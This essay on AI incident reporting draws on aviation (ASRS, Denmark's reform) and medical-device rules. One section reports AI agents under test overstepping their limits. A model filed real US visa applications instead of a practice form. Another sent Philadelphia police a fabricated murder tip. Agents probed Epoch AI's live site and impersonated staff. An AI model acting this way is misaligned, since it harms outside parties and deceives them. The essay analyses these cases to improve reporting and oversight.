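A reporting trigger based on possible harm has to limit how much the reporter may imagine. One way is to let the reporter imagine the event without whatever stopped it, but change nothing else. Without the pharmacist's correction, the patient takes methotrexate every day and may die. Nobody had to stop the misspelled note, so it leads to harm only if the reporter also invents a tired nurse and an allergic patient. If luck prevented the harm, the reporter may replace the lucky circumstance with something ordinary for the time and place, such as another train on a busy line.

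With that limit, it is reasonable to ask how bad the outcome could have been. For a few kinds of event, the possible harm alone is enough to make them reportable. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation if a model helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if a developer lost control of its model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, to which countries must report even one case of smallpox. They would reserve this treatment for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may see that its model gave someone dangerous help but not see what that person did next.

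For most events, the number of remaining safeguards also matters. If the pharmacist corrects the methotrexate order, the nurse and the patient could still have caught the error, but if the patient catches it, no safeguards remained. The reporter should count only safeguards that can fail independently, so a nurse who reads the dose from the same screen and trusts it adds little protection.

What the hospital should expect next time depends on whether luck or design stopped the event. The pharmacist's check is designed to catch wrong doses, and the hospital can expect it to catch most of them again. If a patient happens to notice the error, the hospital was lucky, because the error had already passed every safeguard and the next patient may not notice.

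The remaining question is whether the failure could recur elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues base their near-miss criterion on this question, asking whether a closely averted incident revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries. One of their examples is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers reached an exposed database containing about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the keys that let software act for a user. The exposure did little harm but could have done a great deal, and it warranted an alert under Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

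A simple rule would be to report an event if its outcome could have been serious and at least one other condition holds: no more than one independent safeguard remained, it was stopped by luck, or it could recur elsewhere. Because companies sell the same software to many customers, most AI failures could recur elsewhere, so whether an event is reported would depend mostly on its severity. A hospital that found this too broad could drop the condition about recurrence, but the rule would then exclude the methotrexate order, which the pharmacist caught through a planned check with two more safeguards remaining. Missing such events seems worse than having a broad rule. The pharmacist can't be expected to know whether other hospitals' assistants also drop the word "weekly", so it would be more practical for the pharmacist to judge severity and the application developer to judge whether the failure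 could recur elsewhere.

### Applying the definitions to four cases

Three cases from 2026 involved agents under test. In one, which the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October, a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted the real form on a live State Department website. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, that the department said its systems were never compromised, and that Anthropic itself told the government. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. The department had processed none of them when the episode came to light.

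Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

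Anthropic's model sent the fake murder tip on July 18. By Hoefer's account, the company detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline that started when the company learned of an event would have covered only the last few days or weeks. Anthropic would have had to monitor the test better to warn the police much sooner.

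The third case involved Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* records three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Both organisations published accounts without being legally required to. Epoch proposed that testers obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

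The table applies the definitions and the four questions to these cases and to the pharmacy. None of the bodies concerned has ruled on any of these cases, and several of the answers are open to dispute.

| | Caught methotrexate dose | Visa applications | False police tip | Epoch AI's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard at most | Hazard | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Near harm or an ordinary error; unsettled | Probably not near harm | Possibly near harm | Near harm, if Epoch's defences stopped the agents |
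| CSET | Incident, as a near miss | Incident only if harm was close | Incident if harm was close | Incident, as a near miss |
| US guidance | Neither incident nor near-miss | Control incident | Control incident, if "significant" | Control incident, if "uninstructed" |
| How bad could it have been? | Death | Wasted official time | Wasted time in a murder investigation | Theft of private data |
| What safeguards remained? | Pharmacist, nurse, patient | The department's own checks | Spam filter, detectives | Epoch's defences |
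| Luck or design? | Design | Unclear | Police's design, not Anthropic's | Perhaps Epoch's design, not Trajectory's |
| Could it recur elsewhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report under the four-part rule? | Yes | No | Borderline | Yes |

The US guidance does not cover the pharmacy case, even though the wrong dose could have killed someone, because the assistant stayed within its task and did not compromise any control. The visa applications could have done little damage, but the model had gone from a practice form to a real government service, which Hoefer considers much like the control incidents the agencies describe.

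A good reason to report the visa applications anyway is that the same behaviour could be much more harmful on a different website, but the four-part rule excludes reasons that depend on such a long chain of imagined events. The agencies' definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether an agent crossed a boundary, which is a question about what happened rather than what might have followed. For agents that can act without approval, this kind of trigger seems better than one based on possible harm, and it could also work sooner. If Anthropic had noticed the single application in May and treated it as reportable, it would have had about three months to prevent the other nineteen.

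It is hard to say whether luck or design stopped the police tip. A spam filter blocked it, and somebody designed that filter, but Anthropic had no part in it and could not rely on every police department having one. For the company running the test, a safeguard that belongs to the affected party is closer to luck.

The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to the Epoch case. Nobody told the agents to probe Epoch's site, but Trajectory did tell them never to stop, and it was running an alignment evaluation, a test of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. It is more sensible to treat an instruction as covering what the operator directed, not everything an agent might do to carry it out. Otherwise, an operator could give a vague enough instruction and claim that the agent was only following orders in almost any drastic action it took.

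### Harms too small to trigger a report

The twenty visa applications could be counted as one incident, two or twenty. Whether to count repeats of the same failure separately is another open problem that Sidhu and colleagues list. The answer matters most when each event is too minor to report on its own but the events together are serious enough to report.

Suppose the hospital's assistant rounds sedative doses up slightly, which raises the share of patients who fall from 2% to 2.2%, or from 200 to 220 falls among 10,000 patients. Each dose is within the normal range, so no pharmacist corrects it and no single prescription looks like a near miss. The chance that the assistant caused any given fall is one in eleven. The hospital would probably not notice the increase, because the number of falls would typically vary by about 14 from chance alone. If ten such hospitals pooled their records,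 they would expect 2,200 falls instead of 2,000, with a typical variation of about 44, and would have a good chance of noticing the increase.

Gomez and colleagues found that criteria designed for single events miss harms of this sort. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases to see when each would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They then changed some facts to see whether the result changed. Five cases led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three did not qualify for either. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear.

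The criteria worked less well for sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping events that share a root cause and assessing them together, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with related computer failures. They report that grouping took the images over the threshold of four. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the images never reached four in any one category of harm and only scored three in several. The escalation therefore seems to rest partly on their judgement that the harm was severe. The same team also wrote the criteria and scored the cases. All ten cases were notable enough to have attracted attention, so the exercise gives little indication of how many trivial events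 the criteria would let through.

Grouping does not help much when harm has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. Many of them might be unwell without ChatGPT, and no single conversation shows whether it contributed. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. If its existence alone triggers a report, the trigger is always on and provides no new information, but if it doesn't, the harm goes unreported.

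Their proposed remedy comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude describe overlapping but different things, so nobody can add them together. Developers would then have to monitor those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, somebody would set the thresholds for a report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a given period, or a rate above a fixed limit.

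The method would also work for the pharmacy's near misses. Suppose the hospital reported to the application developer whenever corrections reached ten in 2,000 prescriptions, whether or not any individual correction qualified as a near miss. The old version of the assistant, which usually needs four corrections per 2,000 prescriptions, would cause a false alarm in fewer than one in a hundred batches of that size. The new version, which needs about twelve, would trigger a report in about three quarters of them.

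But a tolerance needs a baseline, and Gomez and colleagues warn that recorded AI incidents are still too few to provide one. Developers own most of the conversation data and have the least incentive to report. If nobody else sets the baselines, each developer will in effect set its own, and an assistant that has rounded sedative doses up since its first day will look normal. The hospital could avoid that mistake by comparing falls before and after it installed the assistant.

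## How aviation gets pilots and controllers to report

A pharmacist who recognises a near miss still has to be willing to report it, and the report has to reach someone who can use it. Aviation has struggled with both problems for fifty years. It has become very good at getting people to report, but a long record of close calls did not prevent a collision near Washington in 2025.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

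On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in Virginia while descending towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crash killed all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach. The pilots took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, while the controller expected them to keep clear of high ground themselves. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend, which it blamed on unclear air traffic procedures.

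About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots. However, NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK* explains that no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines.

A promise to protect the crew would not have saved Flight 514, because United had already heard about its near miss and acted on it. The industry had no way to pass such reports from one company to another. The pharmacy has the same gap, since a hospital across town using the same assistant would not hear about the methotrexate order.

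### How a report passes through NASA

By November 1975, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had set up a reporting scheme. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the scheme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA concluded that more information would come in if NASA received the reports, and NASA took over in 1976. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA designed it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

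Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else with a concern can use the system. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites them to describe "actual or potential" safety deficiencies. Analysts, not reporters, then decide whether an event was a near miss, a hazard or neither.

The reporter gives a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form. This makes the report confidential but not anonymous, so an analyst can call to ask what happened. NASA employs retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots as analysts. Once the analysts have what they need, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy, so nobody can ask the reporter further questions. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved before adding the report to a public database.

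The stamped strip is valuable to a pilot because it proves when the report arrived. Federal rules forbid the FAA to use an ASRS report against the person who sent it. The FAA may still learn about the same event from radar or a controller and open a case. If it finds a violation, it will waive the penalty on these conditions:

- The pilot reported within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
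- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.

The ten days for filing a report run from the violation or from the date when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it, as AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's note, says the waiver cancels the penalty but not the finding of a violation.

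With only ten days to file, pilots often have to decide whether to report before they learn whether the FAA noticed anything. Reporting is therefore a form of insurance against a penalty, and AOPA confirms that pilots often file for the sake of the waiver. This probably affects which problems NASA hears about. The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report that they broke a rule, such as by straying from an assigned altitude, but only public spirit would lead them to report a confusing cockpit display they have not yet misread.

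NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report, with the reporter's name, to the responsible agencies.

When a report describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA sends an alert to the FAA, the airport, the manufacturer or whoever else can fix it, but it can't order them to act. NASA also shares what it learns through the database, newsletters, focused studies and quick responses to data requests, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

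The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first part of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023 and called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture. NASA may be right, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm it.

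### Investigators, employers and flight recorders

The ASRS is one of several channels, and each picks up things that the others miss.

| Channel | What starts it | Who receives the information | Protection for the person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accident investigation | An accident or serious incident | NTSB | None comparable; the findings are public |
| ASRS | Anyone's decision to report | NASA | Confidentiality and the penalty waiver |
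| Airline action programme (ASAP) | An employee's decision to report | The employer, with the FAA | Protection from punishment if the programme accepts the report |
| Automatic flight data (FOQA) | Every flight on an equipped aircraft | The airline's analysts | Limits on how the airline and the FAA use the data |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | A listed event, or anyone's decision to report | Usually the employer, then the national authority | Protection for honest error |

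Accident investigation is mandatory and far more thorough than a telephone call from an ASRS analyst. Congress has made the NTSB responsible for establishing the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the United States, as its chairwoman told lawmakers in testimony about the Washington collision (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The NTSB does not license pilots or regulate airlines. It can study wreckage and recordings, question witnesses and publish its findings, but it has the staff to do this for only a small number of events.

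In an airline action programme, employees report to their own company, and a committee that includes the FAA reviews the reports. One such programme, for charter operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, so more than one person must have reported some of the events. Two accounts of the same event can reveal a misunderstanding that neither person noticed.

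Reports to that programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, winter weather might have raised the January figure, or fewer people might have been taking part. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) describes lower participation as the more likely explanation, because the ASRS stayed busy over the same period. This comparison is rough because the two systems serve different groups of people, and it is possible only because aviation has more than one reporting channel.

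Automatic flight data does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline can search its recordings for landings that were too fast or descents that were too steep, including ones the crew never noticed. The recordings won't usually show why the crew flew that way. Similarly, the hospital's log of proposed and approved doses can reveal errors that nobody noticed, but it won't usually show why someone approved them.

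European law requires reports from many of the people whom the American system only invites to report. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and several other groups to report listed events within 72 hours of learning about them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer should send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Anyone can report other events voluntarily. Accidents and serious incidents also go to independent investigators under a separate regulation.

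Under a compulsory system, people must report their own mistakes, so the regulation restricts how employers and governments may use those reports. The restrictions follow a principle known in aviation as just culture.

### Just culture

Under just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest errors but holds them responsible for gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. The psychologist James Reason describes it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to share safety information and know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), which has a foreword by Reason, uses this description.

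James Reason prefers a just culture to the "no-blame" culture that many organisations tried in the 1990s. No-blame policies did not deal with people who deliberately and repeatedly took dangerous risks, and gave managers no way to separate them from everyone else. Reason reports that in aviation organisations that had begun to make this distinction, only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events were judged culpable. That should reassure most potential reporters, but a one in ten chance of punishment could still keep someone quiet, so staff need to be able to tell beforehand which actions would be judged culpable.

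*Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes how some air traffic companies decide whether to punish someone for an incident. The companies distinguish slips (unintended actions), lapses (unintended failures to act), mistakes (intended actions with unexpected results) and violations (deliberate departures from a rule). EUROCONTROL recommends a substitution test, which asks whether another competent person in the same situation would probably have done the same. Even a violation may not justify punishment, for instance if nobody could have done the job while following the rule. Gross negligence means failing to take even the slightest care, in a way that shows recklessness or wilful disregard for other people's safety.

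A pharmacist who approves the daily methotrexate dose while doing the work of three people has made an honest error, because most competent pharmacists would sometimes do the same. One who approves every order without opening it is probably grossly negligent. A harder case is a pharmacist who has gradually stopped reading closely because the assistant is nearly always right. EUROCONTROL's scheme treats routine rule-breaking as a kind of violation when people do it because they no longer appreciate the danger. But if the whole pharmacy has drifted into the same habit, the substitution test suggests that the hospital should change the way it works rather than punish one person.

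The network also warns about rules that managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident. Under such rules, two people who do the same thing get different treatment because one of them was unlucky. The best time to discover these rules is after a near miss, but staff won't mention them if the first person to do so gets into trouble.

A company can promise not to discipline its staff, but it can't stop prosecutors from charging them or newspapers from naming them. EUROCONTROL found that fear of prosecution and publicity were the two main legal obstacles to reporting in European air traffic control. Denmark changed its law to remove much of the reason for both fears.

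### What happened in Denmark

In 2000, the chairman of the Danish controllers' association explained on prime-time television that fear of punishment was keeping controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. A parliamentary committee took up the matter, and Denmark passed a new reporting law in 2001.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes a Danish law that requires controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports to report listed events or face a possible fine. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, although the regulator publishes statistics.

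If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller can still get immunity, but only by reporting the same event. A controller who thinks the pilot might report it therefore has a strong reason to report it too.

Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, briefed all of them before the reporting system started. Some asked whether they could trust it, and others asked why they should report situations they had simply handled. Naviair kept the reports in a locked compartment that only its investigators could open, and trained those investigators in human factors, the study of how people perform at work. It also told each reporter what the analysis found and replayed radar recordings at safety briefings twice a year.

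The controllers filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year. Naviair had received 15 the year before. EUROCONTROL warns against directly comparing these yearly figures, which writers on just culture often repeat, because the law also required controllers to report many kinds of event for the first time. Losses of separation give a fairer comparison, since controllers already had to report those. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, reports of them rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, or about threefold.

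A threefold increase is still too large to put down to chance. (If both years had the same underlying rate, counts of 15 and 40 would differ by more than three times the usual random variation.) Losses of separation themselves also seem unlikely to have tripled in a year. The most plausible explanation is that controllers had previously concealed most of them, which fits what their association had told the public.

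The Danish figures are good evidence for the reform as a whole, but they don't show which part persuaded people to report, or whether immunity alone would have worked. Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality, a briefing campaign, better feedback and the threat of a fine at about the same time, and nobody tracked a similar country that kept its old law. Pilots' reports also rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), but some of that increase probably came from the new duty to report, since their earlier reporting had been voluntary.

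The figures also do not show that flying became safer. Naviair acknowledges that prevented accidents never appear in the statistics. The best evidence of a benefit is that the reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the regulator and air traffic companies acted on them.

### 15,214 close approaches near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The danger had been on record for years. Among the airport's 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB identified 15,214 encounters in which a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically,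 according to Michigan Public (2025).

These figures come to about 13 close encounters a day and about two very close ones a month. None ended in a collision, which may have made the arrangement look safe. But by the rule of three, 39 months without a collision could rule out only rates above one collision every 13 months (3/39 per month).

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the midair collision between a helicopter and a jet in Washington, D.C., included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. It also blamed the FAA for failing to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations that would have reduced the risk of a collision. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reports that controllers relied too heavily on visual separation, in which pilots watch for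 other aircraft and keep clear of them. The NTSB presented 74 findings and 50 recommendations at its January 2026 board meeting, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

The figures for one airport don't show how often aircraft came equally close at others. But people had recommended changes before the collision, so the NTSB did not have to rely on hindsight. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* describes repeated warnings that the risk was increasing.

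More reports would probably have made little difference here. The FAA needed someone with a duty to examine the record, a threshold that would force a decision, and the authority to move the route. An AI reporting system could fail in the same way if a developer's logs held thousands of dosing errors, all corrected without harm, and nobody checked what they had in common.

### Which parts of the model would work for AI

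Aviation's methods have worked in at least one other industry. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for close calls on American railways, according to its 2025 *Supporting Statement*. But railways are more like aviation than AI is, because they have trained operating staff, a limited number of companies and a regulator that knows both.

The FAA's waiver appeals to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. Most software engineers have no licence and are more likely to worry about their job or a lawsuit against their employer, so an AI regulator would have to offer them some other protection. A pharmacist is much more like a pilot, because they can lose a professional licence and they see the error directly. The aviation model therefore fits professional end users better than developers, although an AI regulator could not waive a penalty imposed by a pharmacy board.

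Aviation also has few manufacturers, and their aircraft change slowly. A report about one Boeing 737 may help every airline that flies the type. An AI assistant's model, instructions or connection to hospital records can change in an afternoon, so a report about it may soon be out of date. But many AI products depend on a few foundation models. A report that traced an error to one of those models could be useful to thousands of organisations if it recorded which version was running.

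Technical details in an AI incident report make it harder to protect the reporter. A report about a confusing runway is still useful without the pilot's name and flight number. But if only one hospital uses a particular assistant with a particular version of a model, those two facts identify the hospital. An intermediary like NASA could keep the technical details from the public and share them only with the companies that need them, but it would have to hold more information for longer than the ASRS does.

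Everyone in aviation has a strong interest in safety. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and a crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline. The developer of a medical AI doesn't usually share the patient's danger, and someone who makes a deepfake wants the harm to happen. AI also causes a wider range of harms than aviation does. Wei and Heim warn that new abilities may appear after a general-purpose model goes into use and create kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. A fixed list of reportable events, like those Danish regulators wrote for each occupation, would miss these incidents. AI would need an open channel like the ASRS alongside any list.

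Denmark's rule for events that two parties witness would transfer more easily to AI incidents. A hospital and an application developer often hold separate records of the same dosing error. If each could get protection only by reporting the error, neither could safely count on the other to stay silent.

The largest gap is in investigation. AI incident databases cover many industries but, as Richards and colleagues observe, lack specialist investigators like aviation's. In *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026), Michael Chatzipanagiotis applies lessons from aviation to the EU's law. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), he argues for separating incident reporting from liability and using independent investigators.

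The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems do neither very well. They require the provider, the company that supplies the system, to report serious incidents to an authority that enforces the Act and to investigate them. Serious incidents under the Act involve actual harm, so aviation would treat most of them as accidents. The NTSB is a better model for them than the ASRS. Confidential reporting would be more useful for the near misses that the Act does not require providers to report, because no injured person needs the facts to claim compensation.

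Independence would also allow an investigator to criticise the regulator. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the helicopter route because it does not answer to the FAA. A company investigating its own product has little reason to tell its regulator that the regulator missed the warnings.

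## How medicine reports device failures and patient harm

Medicine has two kinds of reporting system. Product reporting systems collect reports of device failures for a manufacturer or regulator. Care reporting systems are run for a hospital or a national body, and people use them to report treatment that harmed a patient or nearly did, whatever the cause. Someone could report the methotrexate order to the first kind as a software fault, or to the second as a medication error that a pharmacist caught.

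*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites medical systems as a precedent for AI and calls adverse event reporting "a critical first step" towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation with data. The precedent is mixed. Medical device rules already divide duties along a supply chain, which most AI rules do not. But hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, and it has worked much less well in hospitals than in aviation.

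### Who must report a faulty device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its 1984 reporting rule applied to manufacturers and importers, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). In 1990 Congress extended the reporting requirement to distributors and "user facilities" such as hospitals, according to a later FDA notice. The current reporting duties are in Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

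| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
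| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Any of these that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 work days |

Nursing homes and outpatient clinics also count as user facilities, but doctors' offices do not. Distributors that don't import devices now only have to keep records.

The deadlines run from the day the organisation learns of the event. The current text of eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* covers information that importers receive from any source, including hospitals, individuals and medical journals. A report is required when information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed to the harm, even without proof that it was the cause. User error counts as a contribution, as do bad design and bad labelling, so a hospital still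 has to report harm that it attributes to a nurse's mistake with the device.

US law exempts some software that helps professionals make decisions, so the pharmacy's assistant might not be a device. If it is one, the application developer is probably the manufacturer. If the patient had died, the hospital would have had ten work days to report the death to the developer and the FDA, and the developer would have had 30 days to file its own report. Part 803 would not have required either of them to tell the company that trained the foundation model.

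### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

Device reporting also covers some near misses. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence in the same device, or a similar one the manufacturer sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

This test limits speculation fairly well, because the manufacturer has to imagine only the same failure happening again. But the word "likely" is open to interpretation. The pharmacist misses only 1% of wrong doses, so the developer could claim that one more daily methotrexate order would probably do no harm. That claim is harder to defend under FDA guidance, which treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury is more than remote. A 1% chance of a potentially fatal overdose seems more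 than remote.

The larger problem is that hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions. The pharmacist may tell the developer or the FDA about the corrected dose, but if nobody does, the developer may have nothing to report. The rule relies on manufacturers to report near misses that their customers are more likely to see. Importers already have to report dangerous malfunctions to the manufacturer, and extending that duty to hospitals would close much of the gap. But it would also add paperwork for staff who already leave most harm unreported, as evidence later in this section shows.

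### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and the 943 reports linked to them between 2010 and 2023. Malfunctions accounted for 857 of these reports (91%), compared with 77% of reports about devices without AI. Another 84 reports concerned injuries and two concerned deaths.

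The malfunction rule can produce warnings that a record of injuries would miss. For example, two reports concerned a remote heart-monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but the same failure could kill someone if it happened again.

The reports are weak evidence of which AI devices are dangerous. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. (Babic and colleagues also attribute over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in their own table account for only 82%.) Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are bad. The makers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often customers used each device.

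Many reports also lack basic facts. The comparison below uses Babic and colleagues' figures, except in the second row. They report 73% there, but their counts, 610 of 943, come to 65%.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
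| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The facts that reports do include can mislead. In both "death" reports, relatives of glucose monitor users had told the company about a death, but the reports did not link it to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

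Better forms would fix some of this, but not another problem that Babic and colleagues identify. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device malfunctioned. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. No report about a single patient would reveal this, so somebody has to look at many patients together, as with the slightly rounded sedative doses.

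Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates when they significantly change a device's training data or when the conditions of its use change. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This approach would suit AI better than waiting for individual complaints, but manufacturers need to know what happened to patients to check a device's predictions, and hospitals hold that information.

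Other evidence suggests that public reports miss many of the problems that lead to recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices. They found MAUDE reports for only 52 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and about half of those (22) had no matching report or notice in either source. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, and companies may have found some of the faults through their own testing.

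Among the devices with reports, a reported usage problem was a fairly good warning sign of a recall. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, but with so few recalls the plausible range ran from no effect to more than a tenfold increase. The estimate was similar for devices with reports coded as containing "insufficient information", so even a vague report may be worth following up.

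### Protecting hospital staff who report

A wrong diagnosis, a fall or an infection often involves no faulty device, so hospitals also collect reports about care. *To Err Is Human*, an influential 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, encouraged this. Governments then tried different ways to make reporting safe for staff.

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 uses legal privilege to protect voluntary reports. A hospital can send reports and analyses to a Patient Safety Organization, which studies reports from many hospitals and advises them on improvements. Lawyers generally can't obtain that material for a lawsuit or use it in court, and professional boards can't use it to discipline anyone. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use the record to find out what dose they received. Hospitals must also still file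 any reports that the FDA or a state requires.

Denmark's parliament passed a patient safety law in 2003 that requires health workers to report incidents, hospital owners to act on them and the national health board to share the lessons (Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues, 2005, *The Danish patient safety experience*). The system is confidential, and hospitals pass reports to the national level anonymously. Denmark extended it to primary care, patients and families in 2010 and 2011 (Rabøl and colleagues, 2017, *Incident reporting must result in local action*). Health workers can't face discipline, action by the regulator or criminal penalties on the basis of a report. In 2018, 65% of the incidents reported fell into the "no harm" category (Graversen, 2019).

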